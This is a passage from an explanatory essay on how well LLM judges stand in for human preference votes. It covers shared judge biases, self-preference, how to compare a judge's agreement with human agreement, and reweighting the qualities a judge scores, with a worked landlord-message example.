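For the same reason, a judge can't imitate a divided crowd by voting repeatedly. On a setting that minimises randomness, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times on every pair that Han and Kim repeated. If it voted ten times on the messages to the landlord, the result would probably be 10–0, even if tenants were evenly divided. More randomness would produce some dissenting votes, but their share wouldn't necessarily match the share of tenants who disagree.

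### When all the judges contradict the voter

Three of the judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, were low-cost models from different companies. In the 2,351 battles where all three picked a winner, each disagreed with the human vote about a third of the time, and all three disagreed with it in 15.8% of battles. If their disagreements had been independent, that figure would have been 3.5%.

When all three judges contradict the recorded voter, the judges may share a bias, or the voter may hold a minority view. Suppose that in each battle, 84% of people prefer one output and all three judges choose it. The one recorded voter belongs to the minority 16% of the time, and all the judges then contradict that voter without misjudging what most people like. Now suppose people are unanimous in every battle, but the judges share a bias toward long answers and all choose the wrong output 16% of the time.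 The record looks the same in both cases. Several people would have to vote on each pair to show whether the voter or the judges disagreed with most people.

Han and Kim found two signs that unusual votes explain much of the judges' shared disagreement with voters. The judges were less likely to all disagree with a vote when voters had a clearer overall preference between the two models. Adding up the votes on each pair of models averages out unusual votes, and after this was done, the three judges shared a wrong conclusion on only one of 23 pairs.

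However, Arena (2026) found that language model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer them. In the same analysis, which Han and Kim summarise, twelve models judged 1,460 battles. When all twelve chose the same output, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either people were divided on many of those battles or the judges shared a bias, so a unanimous choice by the judges is poor evidence that people clearly prefer that output.

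Adding judges from other companies doesn't reliably fix this. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on the better model for all 23 pairs and made the same single mistake, so comparing their answers didn't reveal it. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, the majority of eight judges matched the human label (A, B or tie) only about half the time. A small model trained on human preferences did better than all eight combined.

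### What should a judge's agreement be compared with?

In the data-analysis arena run by Sun and colleagues, three LLM judges agreed with the user's vote on 66% to 67% of 500 pairs of reports. That is as good as could be expected if a second user would have agreed with the first only 67% of the time, but the judges are poor substitutes if a second user would have agreed 90% of the time. Each pair had one human vote, so the data can't show how often two users would agree.

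Comparing a judge with several merged votes, but people only with one another, can also make the judge look better than it is. Suppose every voter independently has a 70% chance of choosing the more popular output. Two voters then agree 58% of the time, but a voter agrees with the majority of five others 63% of the time, because the majority is less erratic than a single person. A judge that behaves like one more voter would therefore appear to beat human agreement by five points. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared judges and people against the same kind of merged label, made other corrections, and found that people did better overall on all three of its benchmarks.

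Another solution is to leave the votes unmerged. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* scores each judge against every annotator separately. If five annotators split 3–2, the best possible verdict gets 60%, so the score reflects how divided the annotators were.

Sun and colleagues also examined the reasons for the disagreements. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time and the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, compared with 56.7% and 57.6% on average for the judges. The judges more often chose the analysis with more tool calls (separate operations such as running code), and their explanations emphasised validation and statistical support.

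The users' percentages are puzzling, because across all 2,038 votes users chose the report with more figures only 57% of the time and the one with more pages 50% of the time. Chance can't explain such a large difference between a random sample of 500 and the full set. Going by the full set, users would like figures no more than the judges do.

In the 37 cases where one report had better charts and the other was more correct, the judges chose the more correct one 68% to 78% of the time, while users chose it less than half the time. But the same three judges had decided which report was more correct, so this mainly shows that their verdicts were consistent with their own assessments. The judges' rankings of the models also differed from the users' ranking, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of that difference is surely due to chance, because there were only 500 votes spread over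 12 models.

### Whose priorities does a judge adopt?

LLM judges disagree among themselves too, and often for the same reason as the people in the small human test by Cao and colleagues, who saw the same qualities but ranked them differently. The main part of that study used 21 LLM judges, 50,013 pairs of outputs and 87 qualities. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time on which output had more of a given quality. (This leaves out two judges with a severe position bias. With them, the figure is 83.6%.)

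In one example, 19 language models judged two home-workout plans and split 8–11. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave consistent answers rated the first more insightful. A panel of different models can produce a split vote and may show which qualities conflict. But the 8–11 split reflects these models' priorities, and people could divide quite differently.

Cao and colleagues then changed the judges' priorities without retraining them. They kept each judge's opinion on every quality and calculated the overall verdict from a formula:

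$$P(\text{A is better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k d_k)}}$$

Here $d_k$ records which output has more of quality $k$, $w_k$ is the weight on that quality, and $b$ is a constant. For each of 17 data sources, they chose the weights that best reproduced a set of reference labels, then tested them on other pairs from the same source. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Without one source whose labels were unusually easy to predict from style, the gain was 4.0 points.

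In the landlord example, let $d$ be 1 for firmness, where the firm message leads, and −1 for friendliness, where it trails, with $b=0$. Weights of 0.8 on firmness and 0.3 on friendliness give the firm message a 62% chance of being better. Swapping the weights lowers that to 38%. The judge describes the messages identically in both cases, so its recommendation depends only on the choice of labels.

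A higher agreement score therefore means that the judge matches the source of the labels more closely. In this study, the labels came from people, AI models and the rules of a benchmark, and these sources conflicted. Wordier outputs tended to win in one source and lose in another.

Judges without any reweighting also agree with some people more than others. MultiPref includes both crowd workers and experts, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) looked at pairs on which the two groups' majorities differed. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B matched the crowd on 46% of these pairs and the experts on 34%. Two other models also matched the crowd more often. The paper suggests that these models may have learned the crowd's preferences from their training data, but it didn't test this.

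Fitting one set of weights to a divided group combines its members' preferences, just as a single ranking does. If half the tenants want firmness and half want friendliness, their labels cancel out, and the fitted weights on both qualities end up near zero. The judge's choices would then depend on something else, such as grammar, that neither half cares about most.

Separate weights for each group would avoid this, and they needn't require many labels. On the three sources where Cao and colleagues varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256. Suppose one set of weights predicts that 90% of tenants on bad terms with their landlord would choose the firm message, and another predicts 20% for tenants on good terms. If 60% of tenants are on bad terms, the predicted vote is 62–38 for the firm message. The evaluator would still have to ask tenants to provide the labels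 and to find out how many belong to each group.
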